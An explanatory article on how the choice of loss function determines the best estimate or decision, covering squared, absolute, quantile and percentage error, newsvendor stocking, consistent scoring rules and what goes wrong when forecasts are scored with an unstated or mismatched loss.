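# Choosing a loss function from the real costs of error, and what goes wrong when the objective is mis-specified

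## What a loss function is and how it selects a decision

A loss function is a formula that measures how bad an action or estimate is, given what turns out to be true. Statisticians use loss functions to compare estimators, and forecasters use them to score forecasts. Engineers train machine-learning models by adjusting them to make the average loss on a set of examples as small as they can. The loss function determines what counts as a good answer, so two people with the same data and beliefs but different loss functions can both reason correctly and still choose differently.

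The number a loss function assigns to an error should measure the harm or expense the error causes, in money, health, time or some other unit. Often nobody has checked that it does. A bakery loses some flour and labour if it bakes ten loaves too many, but it loses ten sales and perhaps a few customers if it bakes ten too few. Squaring the error, the most common formula, gives both mistakes the same loss of 100.

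### The parts of a decision

A decision under uncertainty has four parts: the actions open to the decision-maker, the outcomes that could turn up, a probability for each outcome, and a loss for each pair of an action and an outcome. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, writes the loss as L(a, o), the monetary or societal cost of taking action a when the outcome is o. The expected loss of an action is its loss averaged over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

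EL(a) = Σ p(o) × L(a, o), summed over all outcomes o.

The rule is to take the action with the lowest expected loss, which statisticians call the Bayes act. Most practical problems have a Bayes act, and often only one, but two actions can tie, and in odd cases no action attains the minimum.

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. It scores the outcomes by utility, where higher is better. Subtracting each utility from 10 turns it into a loss. The table shows two walkers with the same forecast.

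| | Loss if it rains (60%) | Loss if it stays dry (40%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker A takes the umbrella | 5 | 5 | **5.0** |
| Walker A leaves it at home | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Walker B takes the umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Walker B leaves it at home | 8 | 2 | **5.6** |

Walker A should take the umbrella and walker B should leave it. They agree about the weather and rank the outcomes the same way: dry with free hands is best, dry with an umbrella is next, and wet is worst. But the gaps between the outcomes differ in size. For A, getting wet is 5 units worse than carrying the umbrella, while for B it is only 2 units worse.

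So a loss function has to specify how much worse one outcome is than another, because a ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine a decision. Its zero and unit can be arbitrary, since adding the same constant to every loss, or multiplying every loss by the same positive number, does not change which action is best. The choice of 10 above therefore did not affect the decision.

Regret is the loss from the decision taken minus the loss from the best decision in hindsight. If it rains, walker A's best action was to take the umbrella at a loss of 5, so leaving it at home has a regret of 10 − 5 = 5. If it stays dry, the best action was to leave it, so taking it has a regret of 5 − 0 = 5. The expected regrets are 0.4 × 5 = 2 for taking and 0.6 × 5 = 3 for leaving. The gap of 1 equals the gap between the expected losses, because regret subtracts the smallest possible loss for each kind of weather,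 and that amount does not depend on what the walker does.

Minimizing loss and minimizing regret can lead to different decisions when the decision-maker doesn't average over outcomes. Suppose walker B distrusts the forecast and wants only to limit the worst case. The worst loss is 6 with the umbrella and 8 without, so B takes it to limit loss. But the worst regret is 4 with the umbrella (carrying it for nothing) and 2 without, so B leaves it at home to limit regret.

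### Averaging over samples and averaging over beliefs

The walker has only a probability of rain, but most statistical decisions are made after collecting data, and "expected loss" can then mean two different things. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, uses the example of a factory inspector who must accept or reject a lot of goods after checking only a sample. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a good lot has 10% defective items and a bad lot has 50%. Accepting a bad lot costs 6, and rejecting a good one costs 4. The inspector checks a single item and rejects the lot if that item is defective.

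A frequentist asks how this rule would perform over many repeated samples from the same kind of lot. With good lots it wrongly rejects 10% of the time, for an average loss of 0.4. With bad lots it wrongly accepts half the time, for an average loss of 3. The frequentist calculates these expected losses, one for each possible state of the world, without assuming which state is likelier. Together they are the rule's risk function, to which Wald also adds the cost of sampling. A Bayesian asks what to do about this particular lot after seeing the item. If good and bad lots are equally common and the item is sound, the probability that the lot is bad falls to about 36%. Accepting then has an expected loss of about 2.1 and rejecting about 2.6, so the inspector accepts. If the item is defective, the probability of a bad lot rises to 83% and rejecting is clearly better.

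The two averages can be combined if someone is willing to put probabilities on the states. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, defines the Bayes solution as the procedure that minimises the risk function averaged over these prior probabilities. With even odds, the inspector's rule has an average risk of (0.4 + 3) / 2 = 1.7, against 3 for accepting every lot and 2 for rejecting every lot. Without prior probabilities, there may be no best procedure. Here the risk functions cross, because accepting every lot has the lowest risk if all lots are good and rejecting every lot has the lowest risk if all are bad.

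### Three jobs for a loss function

So far, we have used the loss to evaluate actions. In statistics, the action is often just reporting a number. For this case, *Some Thoughts About the Design of Loss Functions* (Hennig and Kutlukaya, 2007) distinguishes three tasks that people tend to conflate.

When a shop predicts next year's turnover, the loss function compares the prediction with the actual figure once the year is over. Because the shop can observe the actual figure, it can say fairly concretely what an error of a given size costs.

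A medical trial estimates the average effect of a treatment. That average effect is a parameter, a quantity that a statistical model defines. The loss compares the estimate with this parameter, which nobody ever observes directly.

A loss function can define a fitting method. Least squares, the usual way to draw a line through data, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The loss here measures how well a line summarises points that the analyst already has. Sometimes that summary is the whole problem. For example, a company can place storerooms to minimise the total delivery distance to its shops without predicting or estimating anything.

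The right loss can differ between these jobs even within one subject. Hennig and Kutlukaya give the example of a treatment effect. Once a prediction for a single patient is wrong enough to be useless, further error hardly matters, so the loss should level off. The estimate of the average effect guides the care of many patients, so the harm keeps growing with the error, and a steeply rising loss such as squared error could be appropriate.

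Least squares can give larger squared prediction errors than another fitting method, although with plenty of data it is often a sensible choice for keeping them small. Hennig and Kutlukaya show this with artificial data that lie almost exactly on a line, except for one point far away from it. They compare least squares with least median of squares, which minimises the median squared distance and so in effect ignores the stray point. They remove one point at a time, fit the line to the rest, and predict the missing point. When the missing point is an ordinary one, least median of squares predicts it almost perfectly, while least squares does worse because the stray point pulls its line away from the others. When the missing point is the stray one, both methods fit about the same line and miss badly. The total squared prediction error is much larger for least squares, even though least squares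 minimises squared error on the points used to fit the line.

They acknowledge that the result is fragile. If several more stray points are clustered elsewhere, least squares wins, because each of those points helps it predict the others.

They also ran a simulation that separates fitting from prediction in another way. They drew 10,000 samples of 20 observations from an exponential distribution (a skewed distribution that often describes waiting times) and estimated its median, which is the best single prediction under absolute error. The direct method uses the sample median, which minimises the sum of absolute errors on the data. The indirect method estimates the distribution's one parameter and calculates the median from it. The indirect method came closer in 6,098 of the 10,000 samples, but it correctly assumed that the distribution was exponential. If that assumption is false, the indirect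 method can do quite badly, whereas the sample median works reasonably well for a wide range of distributions.

A related mistake is to think that each statistical model has its own "true" loss function, the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the model makes the observed data. Hennig and Kutlukaya had met this view in private correspondence and reject it. Minimising the negative log-likelihood is a method of fitting the model, called maximum likelihood. If the model is correct, this method gives the best estimates in large samples under a family of symmetric losses. But that does not establish which quantity the user needs or whether guessing too high is as bad as guessing too low. These depend on the user's situation and cannot be learned by modelling the data.

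### How squared error became the default

In the early nineteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace and Carl Friedrich Gauss both weighed errors by their size when working out how to combine imperfect measurements. Laplace minimised the expected absolute error, which he could calculate in practice only when the errors followed the normal distribution. Gauss criticised this choice and preferred the squared error. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in 1823 he replaced his earlier justification of least squares, which relied on the most probable value, with one that used average loss and did not assume a particular law of error. In 1887 the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote, in a passage quoted in the textbook chapter *Decision functions*, that Gauss and Laplace had sought the value "which may most advantageously be assigned" more than the value most likely to be right, and that they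 had considered both how often errors occur and how serious they are.

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, turned this into a general theory in the 1940s. His 1950 book covers any set of possible decisions and treats the older problems of statistics as special cases with different losses. If every wrong conclusion in a hypothesis test has a loss of 1 and every right one a loss of 0, the risk is the probability of error. If the loss of an estimate is its squared distance from the truth, the risk of an unbiased estimator (one that is right on average) is its variance. Much earlier work had searched for unbiased estimators with the smallest variance, and Wald could point out that this amounted to choosing squared error as the loss.

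Wald called the loss a datum of the problem, something the statistician receives along with the data, and did not explain where it should come from. For the factory inspector, he used a loss proportional to how far the share of defects lies on the wrong side of a limit, with one constant for accepting bad lots and another for rejecting good ones. He conceded that such numbers may be hard to find, especially when the decision is whether to accept a scientific hypothesis, and offered the 0-or-1 loss as a fallback. Hennig and Kutlukaya argue that mathematics cannot settle the choice, because proving that one loss function is the best would require a second loss function to score the candidates, and the second would also need to be justified.

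In practice, people mostly default to squared error. Hennig and Kutlukaya attribute this to its simple mathematics and to people's habit of using methods that are already standard. The slope of a squared error is proportional to the error, so fitting a straight line only requires solving a few linear equations. The absolute error has a kink at zero, and the line that minimises it generally can't be found this way. Ease of calculation was a very good reason to use squared error in 1823, but it is a weak one for somebody who only wants to compare finished forecasts, since a computer can average any loss. Training a model is different because the computer has to be able to minimise the loss.

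The social reason for using squared error has lasted better. Hennig and Kutlukaya report that, in their experience, referees demand a justification for a purpose-built loss but not for squared error. They concede that the referees have a point, because a researcher who is free to design the loss can use it to shape the result.

Gneiting reviewed the 2008 volumes of twelve journals and found 208 papers that summarised forecasting performance with an average score. Of these, 177 used squared error, 51 used absolute error and 17 used absolute percentage error, which is the absolute error divided by the true value. Some papers used more than one. He also collected four surveys of businesses and other organisations. The journal percentages below are calculated from his counts.

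| Where | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting journals (57 papers) | 77% | 40% | 23% |
| Statistics journals (28 papers) | 79% | 25% | 4% |
| Econometrics journals (14 papers) | 93% | 14% | 7% |
| Meteorology journals (109 papers) | 90% | 17% | 2% |
| Business survey, 1982 | 27% | 19% | 9% |
| Business survey, 1995 | 10% | 25% | 52% |
| Business survey, 2006 | 6% | 20% | 45% |
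| Business survey, 2007 | 9% | 36% | 44% |

Squared error leads in every group of journals, while in the three later surveys it comes last and percentage error leads. The figures are old and the two halves of the table count different things (papers in one, survey respondents in the other), but the contrast is large. Gneiting's guess is that firms mostly forecast demand, sales or costs, which are never negative, so percentages make sense. That may well be why firms can use percentage error, but it doesn't show that a forecast 10% too high costs a firm the same as one 10% too low, as the formula assumes. Squared error also treats forecasts that are too high or too low by the same amount as equally bad.

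## Mean, median or quantile: which estimate each loss calls for

Suppose a supplier's last five deliveries arrived 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 days late, and a planner has to enter a single estimate of the next delay into a schedule. If the planner treats the five delays as equally likely, the expected loss of an estimate is its average loss over the five. The table shows the total loss for each of five estimates under three loss functions, with the lowest in each column in bold.

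| Estimate (days) | Squared error | Absolute error | Each day too low costs 3, each day too high costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 330 | 22 | 64 |
| 3 | 295 | **21** | 57 |
| 4 | 270 | 22 | **54** |
| 6 | **250** | 28 | 56 |
| 10 | 330 | 40 | 60 |

The planner should enter 6 days under squared error (the mean of the delays), 3 under absolute error (the median) and 4 under the unequal costs in the last column (the 75% quantile). Kolassa argued in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020) that each error measure calls for its own one-number summary of the same uncertainty.

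### Squared, absolute and all-or-nothing loss

The squared error of an estimate x for a delay y is (x − y)², which has a slope of 2(x − y). The five delays sum to 30, so the slopes of their squared errors add up to 2(5x − 30). This sum is negative when x is below 6 and positive when x is above 6, so the total squared error is lowest at 6, the mean. With n outcomes, the slope of the total is zero when nx equals the sum of the outcomes, which makes x their mean.

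*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (Brehmer, 2017) gets the same result without calculus. The expected squared error of any estimate equals the expected squared error of the mean plus the squared distance between the estimate and the mean. For the five delays, the total squared error for an estimate x is 250 + 5 × (x − 6)², so an estimate of 3 gives 250 + 45 = 295. No estimate the planner chooses can reduce the 250, and 196 of it comes from the 20-day delay.

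With absolute error, the best estimate is the median, which here is 3 days, with equally many delays on each side. Raising the estimate slightly moves it away from every delay below it and closer to every delay above it, by the same amount. Between 2 and 3 days, two delays are below the estimate and three are above, so raising it reduces the total error. Between 3 and 4 days, three are below and two are above, so raising it increases the total. With an even number of outcomes, a range of estimates may be equally good, such as any number from 3 to 4 for a fair die.

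The sliding argument depends only on how many delays lie on each side, not on how far away they are. If the longest delay had been 200 days instead of 20, the median would still be 3, but the mean would rise to 42. Whether the median's insensitivity to long delays is an advantage depends on what the estimate is for. If the planner's firm loses a fixed sum for every day of delay, it should budget for 6 days per delivery, because five such deliveries are 30 days late in total. A budget based on the median would cover only half of that.

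All-or-nothing loss applies the 0-or-1 loss from hypothesis testing to estimates and counts every inexact estimate as wrong. The estimate least likely to be wrong is the mode, the most likely value. The textbook chapter *Loss functions* derives this result alongside those for the mean and the median. The mode doesn't help the planner much, because each of the five delays occurred once and they all tie.

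For a quantity that varies continuously, an estimate has zero probability of being exactly right, so the loss needs some tolerance. Gneiting shows that the best estimate is then the midpoint of whichever interval of the permitted width contains the most probability. If the planner accepts any error of up to a day and a half, the best estimate is 2.5 days, which is within that tolerance for four of the five delays. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, this midpoint approaches the mode. Gneiting could not determine whether any loss function calls for exactly the mode.

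These differences disappear when the distribution is symmetric with a single peak, because the mean, median and mode are then equal. Gneiting cites a 1969 theorem by Granger that extends this to other losses that penalize overestimates and underestimates equally, even losses that level off for large errors. So the choice between such losses affects the best estimate mainly when outcomes are skewed, as delays, costs and sales usually are. If overestimates and underestimates are not equally harmful, the choice of loss matters for symmetric distributions too.

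### Unequal costs and quantiles

Let u be the cost of each unit by which the estimate is too low, and o the cost of each unit by which it is too high. Write F(x) for the probability that the outcome is at or below x. Raising the estimate by one small unit has two effects:

- If the outcome is below the estimate, the error grows and costs another o. This happens with probability F(x).
- If the outcome is above the estimate, the error shrinks and saves u. This happens with probability 1 − F(x).

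It is worth raising the estimate as long as the expected saving, u × (1 − F(x)), exceeds the expected extra cost, o × F(x). The two are equal when

F(x) = u / (u + o).

The best estimate is the quantile whose level is the unit cost of estimating too low divided by the sum of the unit costs of estimating too low and too high. When the two costs are equal, the level is 1/2, which gives the median again.

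In the planner's case, u is 3 and o is 1, so the level is 3/4. Only 60% of the delays are 3 days or less, but 80% are 4 days or less, so 4 is the smallest estimate that covers at least 75% of them. Moving from 3 to 4 adds 1 to the total for each of the three shorter delays and subtracts 3 for each of the two longer ones, so the total falls from 57 to 54. Moving from 4 to 5 adds 4 and subtracts only 3.

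If estimating too low cost four times as much as estimating too high, instead of three times, the quantile level would be 80%, and every estimate from 4 to 20 days would have the same total cost of 70. Five observations give almost no information about where the 80% quantile lies between those two values. The further apart the two costs are, the more the best estimate depends on rare outcomes, about which there is usually little data.

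The quantile formula also requires the penalty for each error to be proportional to its size. Suppose the planner instead squares each error and triples the result when the estimate is too low. The best estimate, which statisticians call an expectile, then rises from 4 to 10 days. At 10, the single longer delay is 10 days away, which counts as 30 after tripling, and the shorter ones are 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 30 days away in total, so the weighted distances on the two sides balance. Saying only that "too low is three times as bad" therefore doesn't determine the estimate, because both 4 and 10 fit that description.

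### The newsvendor problem

The best-known use of the quantile formula is in deciding how much stock to order. In the newsvendor problem, a seller orders once, before knowing demand. Each missing unit costs u, usually the profit on a lost sale, and each surplus unit costs o, usually what the seller paid for it minus what it can still be sold for.

In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, a shop makes $25 on each ornament it sells and loses $15 on each one left over. Demand will be 5, 6, 7 or 8 ornaments, with probabilities of 20%, 25%, 30% and 25%. The shop should stock one more ornament as long as the chance of selling it is above 15 / (25 + 15) = 37.5%. The chance of selling a seventh is 55% and the chance of selling an eighth is 25%, so the shop should order 7. The expected costs of ordering 6, 7 and 8 are $23, $16 and $21.

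For larger quantities it is easier to use a continuous distribution. Suppose demand is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, each missing unit costs 9, and each surplus unit costs 1. The best order is then the 9 / (9 + 1) = 90% quantile of demand. This quantile lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so the best order is 100 + 1.28 × 20, or about 126 units.

Rossi, in *The Newsvendor problem*, derives the expected cost of any order Q when demand is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

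C(Q) = (o + u) × σ × [φ(z) + z × Φ(z)] − u × (Q − μ), where z = (Q − μ) / σ.

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z and Φ(z) is the probability below z. The table breaks down the cost of two orders.

| Order | Average shortage | Average surplus | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the mean) | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 × 9 + 8.0 × 1 ≈ 80 |
| 126 (the 90% quantile) | 0.9 | 26.9 | 0.9 × 9 + 26.9 × 1 ≈ 35 |

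Ordering the mean costs more than twice as much as ordering the quantile, even though 100 is a good forecast of average demand. The best policy leaves about 27 units unsold in a typical period. A manager who looked only at the leftovers would probably conclude the shop was ordering too much.

At the best order, the formula simplifies to (o + u) × σ × φ(z), so the expected cost is proportional to the standard deviation. If better forecasting cut the standard deviation to 10, the best order would fall to about 113 and its expected cost to about 17.5. The shop therefore needs to know how uncertain demand is as well as its mean. The best order also depends on the shape of the distribution. If high demand is more common than the normal curve implies, 126 is too low.

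### What happens when nobody names the loss

Clients often ask forecasters simply to "predict" something, then score the predictions with whatever error measure is usual. Gneiting shows how badly this can go by simulating 100,000 daily values of an imaginary asset. Each value is the square of a normally distributed number whose variance depends on the previous day, so there are many small values and occasional large ones. The long-run average is 1.

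Three forecasters predict each day's value. The statistician knows how the values arise and reports each day's true mean. The optimist always says 5, and the pessimist always says 0.05. Gneiting adds a fourth forecaster, who knows as much as the statistician and also knows which loss will be used for scoring. Relative error in the last column is the absolute error divided by the forecast.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error (1 = 100%) | Relative error |
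|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Knows the loss | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Of the statistician, the pessimist and the optimist, the statistician does best only under squared error. The pessimist, who ignores all the data, does best under absolute error and percentage error, and the optimist does best under relative error.

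The absolute-error result comes from the skew. A squared normal number falls below its mean about 68% of the time, so the statistician, who forecasts the mean, is too high on about that share of days. The pessimist's forecast is too high on roughly one day in five, and never by more than 0.05. Its average error of 0.96 happens to be slightly less than the statistician's 0.97. The median, which is only 0.455 times the mean, minimizes expected absolute error, and the fourth forecaster scores 0.86 by reporting it. Knowledge of the market is therefore still useful under absolute error, but the statistician used it to forecast the mean instead of the median.

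Another problem with percentage error is that it becomes enormous on days when the value is extremely close to zero. On those days it is almost equal to the forecast divided by the value, so the scores are nearly proportional to the forecasts. The optimist's forecast is 100 times the pessimist's, so the optimist's score is also about 100 times as large. Any forecast above zero has an infinite expected percentage error here, and the six- and seven-digit scores in the table come largely from a few days with tiny values. The fourth forecaster wins by reporting one ten-billionth every day, which gives an error of almost exactly 100% each time and a score thousands of times lower than anyone else's.

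### Consistent losses

Gneiting's remedy is to settle the question before anyone makes a forecast. The client should either announce the loss function or name the quantity, such as the mean or the 90% quantile, and then score the forecasts with a loss that is consistent for that quantity. A loss S is consistent for a quantity t if, for every distribution the forecaster might believe in, reporting t has an expected loss at least as low as reporting anything else:

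E[S(t, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)] for every report x, where Y is the outcome.

The loss is strictly consistent if no other report does equally well. Strict consistency is the useful property because, as Brehmer points out, a loss that gives every forecast the same score is consistent for any quantity.

Squared error is consistent for the mean, but it isn't alone. Under mild smoothness conditions, the losses consistent for the mean are exactly those of the form

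S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x) × (y − x),

where φ is a convex function, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. (This φ has nothing to do with the normal curve above.) Geometrically, the loss is the gap at y between the curve and the straight line that touches it at x. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error. For positive quantities, choosing φ(x) = −log x gives y/x − log(y/x) − 1, a loss that some economists recommend for scoring forecasts of how much asset prices will fluctuate.

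The logarithmic loss is far from symmetric. If the truth is 10, a forecast of 5 has a loss of 0.31 and a forecast of 15 has a loss of 0.07. It still calls for the mean. Over the planner's five delays, its average is 0.56 for an estimate of 6 days and 0.86 for an estimate of 3. So a loss that penalizes low forecasts more heavily doesn't always call for a forecast above the mean. Squared error and its multiples are the only symmetric losses consistent for the mean.

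All these losses have the same best forecast, but they can rank two imperfect ones differently. For the delays, estimates of 2 and 10 days have the same total squared error, 330, but the average logarithmic loss is 1.46 for 2 days and only 0.67 for 10. An honest forecaster who is asked for the mean knows what to report, but when every available forecast is flawed, the choice between them should still depend on the real cost of their errors.

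For a quantile at level α, the standard consistent loss is the one in the planner's last column, with the two unit costs in the ratio α to 1 − α. Forecasters often call it the pinball loss. The other consistent losses apply the same formula after transforming both the forecast and the outcome with an increasing function, such as the logarithm. Consistent losses for expectiles combine the unequal weights with the formula for the mean.

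Some quantities have no strictly consistent loss of their own. Conditional value-at-risk, also called expected shortfall, is an important example in finance. It is the average amount lost in, say, the worst tenth of cases. *Coherence and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2013) gives a short proof of a condition that any quantity with such a loss must meet, and that conditional value-at-risk fails. If the same report minimises the expected loss under each of two distributions, it must also minimise the expected loss when a coin toss decides which distribution applies, because that expected loss is the average of the other two.

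One investment loses 10 for certain. Another loses 20 with probability 5% and nothing otherwise, so its worst tenth is half 20s and half zeros. Both average 10 in their worst tenth. If a coin toss decides between them, a loss of 20 has probability 2.5% and a loss of 10 has probability 50%. The worst tenth is then one quarter 20s and three quarters 10s, which average 12.5. A strictly consistent loss function would still have to call for 10, which is wrong. Statisticians say that the average of the worst tenth is not elicitable.

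The variance alone has no strictly consistent loss either, because two different fixed amounts each have a variance of zero and a coin toss between them does not. It does have one, as Brehmer describes, if the forecaster reports it together with the mean. Fissler and Ziegel had already proved that expected shortfall has one if the forecaster also reports value-at-risk, the quantile where the worst tenth begins. A bank that records only its expected-shortfall forecasts can still test whether they are roughly right, but it can't rank two forecasting methods by their average loss.

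An expectile is another alternative to expected shortfall. Regulators and theorists want a risk measure to be "coherent", which means, among other things, that merging two portfolios never raises the measured risk above the sum of their separate risks. Value-at-risk can violate this. Ziegel shows that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, expectiles are the only ones with a strictly consistent loss.

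### Sporadic demand

A much more ordinary version of the mismatch arises with spare parts and other items that sell only occasionally. Suppose a shop sells an average of one unit every three days, and daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that arrive at a steady rate. The shop then sells nothing on 72% of days.

A forecast of zero is wrong by the day's demand, so its mean absolute error equals the mean demand, 0.33. A forecast of one third, the true mean, is too high by a third on the 72% of days with no demand, which contributes 0.24 to its mean absolute error. Errors above and below the mean always balance, so the remaining days contribute another 0.24, for a total of 0.48. The zero forecast therefore has about 30% less absolute error, but a shop that followed it would never stock the item. Squared error ranks the mean forecast first, at 0.33 compared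 with 0.44 for zero.

Forecasting zero gives the lowest mean absolute error here because zero is the median. The textbook chapter *Error measures* makes the same point with Poisson demand of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units per period, and the result holds for any Poisson average below about 0.69. It does not require a Poisson distribution. *Forecasting Performance Evaluation and Reporting* quotes a rule from the forecaster Steve Morlidge that if at least half of the periods have no demand, forecasting zero gives the lowest mean absolute error, however large the other demands are.

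Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013), in *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, compared the zero forecast with two proper forecasting methods, exponential smoothing and Croston's method. They ran all three on 100,000 simulated periods for each kind of demand, using the best-scoring settings for each method. Exponential smoothing forecasts with an average that gives recent periods more weight. Croston's method smooths order sizes and the gaps between orders separately, then divides the smoothed size by the smoothed gap.

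| Simulated demand | Error measure | Exponential smoothing | Croston's method | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always single units, in 20% of periods | Absolute | 0.32 | 0.32 | **0.20** |
| | Squared | 0.17 | **0.16** | 0.20 |
| Orders of varying size, in 20% of periods | Absolute | 1.26 | 1.23 | **0.77** |
| | Squared | 7.10 | **6.83** | 7.36 |
| Orders of varying size, in 50% of periods | Absolute | 2.38 | 2.29 | **1.94** |
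| | Squared | 16.02 | **15.60** | 18.97 |

The same thing happens with real inventories. According to *The objectives of forecasting* (2012), a blog post from the software company SAS, Teunter compared methods on 5,000 items with sporadic demand. Forecasting zero had a lower error than a moving average, exponential smoothing, bootstrapping and three variants of Croston's method.

Prestwich and colleagues also call squared error unreliable. They take it as an axiom that Croston's method is better than exponential smoothing, which is better than always forecasting zero. But when they simulated demand that comes in streaks, exponential smoothing had a lower squared error (0.245) than Croston's method (0.264). That ranking is probably right, and the axiom looks like the weaker part of their argument. In the simulation, the chance of demand is 70% after a period with demand and 30% after a period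 without, so recent demand helps predict what comes next. A constant forecast of the long-run mean would have a squared error of 0.25, slightly worse than exponential smoothing.

Even with the right mean, the shop doesn't know how much to stock. If it restocks every day, and a missing unit costs 9 and an unsold one costs 1, as in the newsvendor example, it needs the 90% quantile of daily demand. The chance of selling at most one unit is 96%, so it should stock one. The expected daily cost is then about 1.2, compared with 3 for stocking nothing. The shop can't order the mean of one third of a unit, and rounding it to the nearest unit gives zero.

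### Why percentage error rewards low forecasts

Percentage error puts products that sell in tens and products that sell in thousands on the same scale, but it does so by dividing the error by actual sales. If sales can't be negative, a forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, while the percentage error of a forecast that is too high has no limit. Kolassa's *Shortcomings of the MAPE* gives the example of an actual value of 1, where a forecast of 0 is wrong by 100% and a forecast of 5 is wrong by 400%.

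An error of one day in estimating the planner's delays counts as 100% when the delay was 1 day and as 5% when it was 20 days. Percentage error is therefore absolute error with each outcome weighted by one over its size, and the estimate that minimizes it is the weighted median. The weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/20, which add up to 2.13. The 1-day delay has slightly less than half the total weight, and the 1-day and 2-day delays together have more than half, so the weighted median is 2 days. Its average percentage error is 55%, compared with 72% for the ordinary median of 3 days and 184% for the mean of 6 days.

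Percentage error favors low forecasts even when the data aren't skewed. For the roll of a fair die, forecasting the mean of 3.5 gives an average percentage error of 71%, according to *Error measures*. A forecast of 3 lowers this to 61%, and a forecast of 2, the best possible, lowers it to 52%. A forecaster whose bonus depends on this measure could earn it by cutting all the software's forecasts by a fixed percentage. Tofallis, in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, finds that when firms use percentage error to choose between forecasting methods, they systematically select methods whose predictions are too low.

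Percentage error is also undefined when the outcome is zero. Some software leaves out periods without sales, so a forecast of 1,000 for such a period is scored no worse than a forecast of 100. A "symmetric" version divides by the average of the forecast and the outcome, which gives every positive forecast an error of 200% when the outcome is zero. A third version divides total absolute error by total demand. This avoids the division by zero, but for a single product it is absolute error in different units, so it calls for the median and handles sporadic demand just as badly.

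Companies usually want the forecasts for their shops to sum to the forecast for the region. Means always add up this way, but other summaries generally don't. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs* (2022) gives an example with two shops whose demands are independent and skewed, each with a mean of 2.

| Error measure | Best forecast for each shop | Sum of the two | Best forecast for both together |
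|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Absolute error | 1.68 | 3.36 | 3.67 |
| Absolute percentage error | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.67 |

Under percentage error, the best regional forecast is nearly twice the sum of the best shop forecasts, although all three describe the same customers.

Tofallis proposes replacing percentage error with the logarithm of the forecast divided by the outcome. Forecasting half the true value and forecasting twice the true value then count as equally bad, which removes the bias towards low forecasts. Minimising the squared logarithm for the five delays gives their geometric mean, about 3.4 days, rather than their arithmetic mean, and minimising its absolute value gives the median, 3 days.

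A firm that wants mean forecasts and errors on a common scale can divide each product's squared errors by a number fixed in advance, such as the average squared error of a simple forecast on past data. The best forecast for each product is still its mean, because that number doesn't depend on how the new forecast turns out.

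## Turning the consequences of error into a loss function

The delivery planner example assumed costs of 3 per day of underestimation and 1 per day of overestimation. In a real problem, someone has to find these numbers by tracing a wrong estimate through to the damage it does. The steps below are in a sensible order, though people often have to return to earlier steps after working through later ones.

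### Following an error to its consequences

A loss function should be based on the decision that uses the estimate, so the same estimate can need a different loss for each decision. A traveller who estimates that the trip to the airport takes an hour uses that number to choose when to leave home, so the loss should measure the consequences of leaving at that time. A taxi firm that used the same estimate to quote a fixed fare would lose a little money for every extra minute on the road.

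The next step is to work out separately what happens when the number is too high and when it is too low. If the traveller allows too much time, she waits at the gate, and we can assume she would pay $0.50 to avoid each minute of waiting. If she allows too little, she misses the flight and buys another ticket for $300.

The loss function should also reflect how the harm changes as the error gets bigger. A traveller who arrives early for a flight loses time in proportion to how early she is. If she misses the flight, the harm is the same whether she is five minutes late or an hour late, so that side of the loss is flat. A hospital that underestimates how many beds it needs faces harm that grows faster than the error, because it can cover a shortage of two beds with overtime but has to turn patients away if it is short of twenty.

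Losses can also jump at a cut-off, as the traveller's does from nothing to $300 when the gate closes. If her trip time is normally distributed with a mean of 60 minutes and a standard deviation of 15, her expected loss is lowest when she allows about 95 minutes. It is then about $20, mostly from waiting, compared with $56 if she allows 75 minutes and $153 if she allows 60. The quantile formula for unequal unit costs can't produce this answer, because a missed flight has no cost per minute of lateness.

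Structures and rivers also have cut-offs. Underestimating the load on a beam by 5% may have no effect if the beam has strength to spare, but may cause a collapse if it doesn't. For a river that could top a flood barrier, Cressie (2022), in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment*, suggests multiplying the loss by a weight that depends on whether the water passes the critical height. The statistician W. Edwards Deming and the writer and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb have both complained that people choose loss functions for mathematical convenience, when real losses are often lopsided and jump at a limit. They are right about the beam, but a smooth loss does little harm if the load never comes near the limit, so modellers should check how often a cut-off would matter.

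### Comparing errors across cases

An error of 500 people is half the population of a town of 1,000 but only 0.05% of a city of a million. The decision again determines whether the loss should depend on absolute or relative error. If each miscounted person costs a town a fixed amount of grant money, absolute error is right. If an error matters only when it is large compared with the town's budget, relative error is better.

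There are also choices in between. Coleman (2025), in *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, uses the formula

loss = |error|^p × (true value)^q,

where p is positive and controls how fast the loss grows with the error, while q is negative and discounts errors in large places. Setting p = 1 and q = −1 gives percentage error, and moving q up to 0 gives absolute error. With p = 1 and q = −1/2, an error of 500 people counts about 32 times as much in the town as in the city, but a 5% error counts about 32 times as much in the city as in the town.

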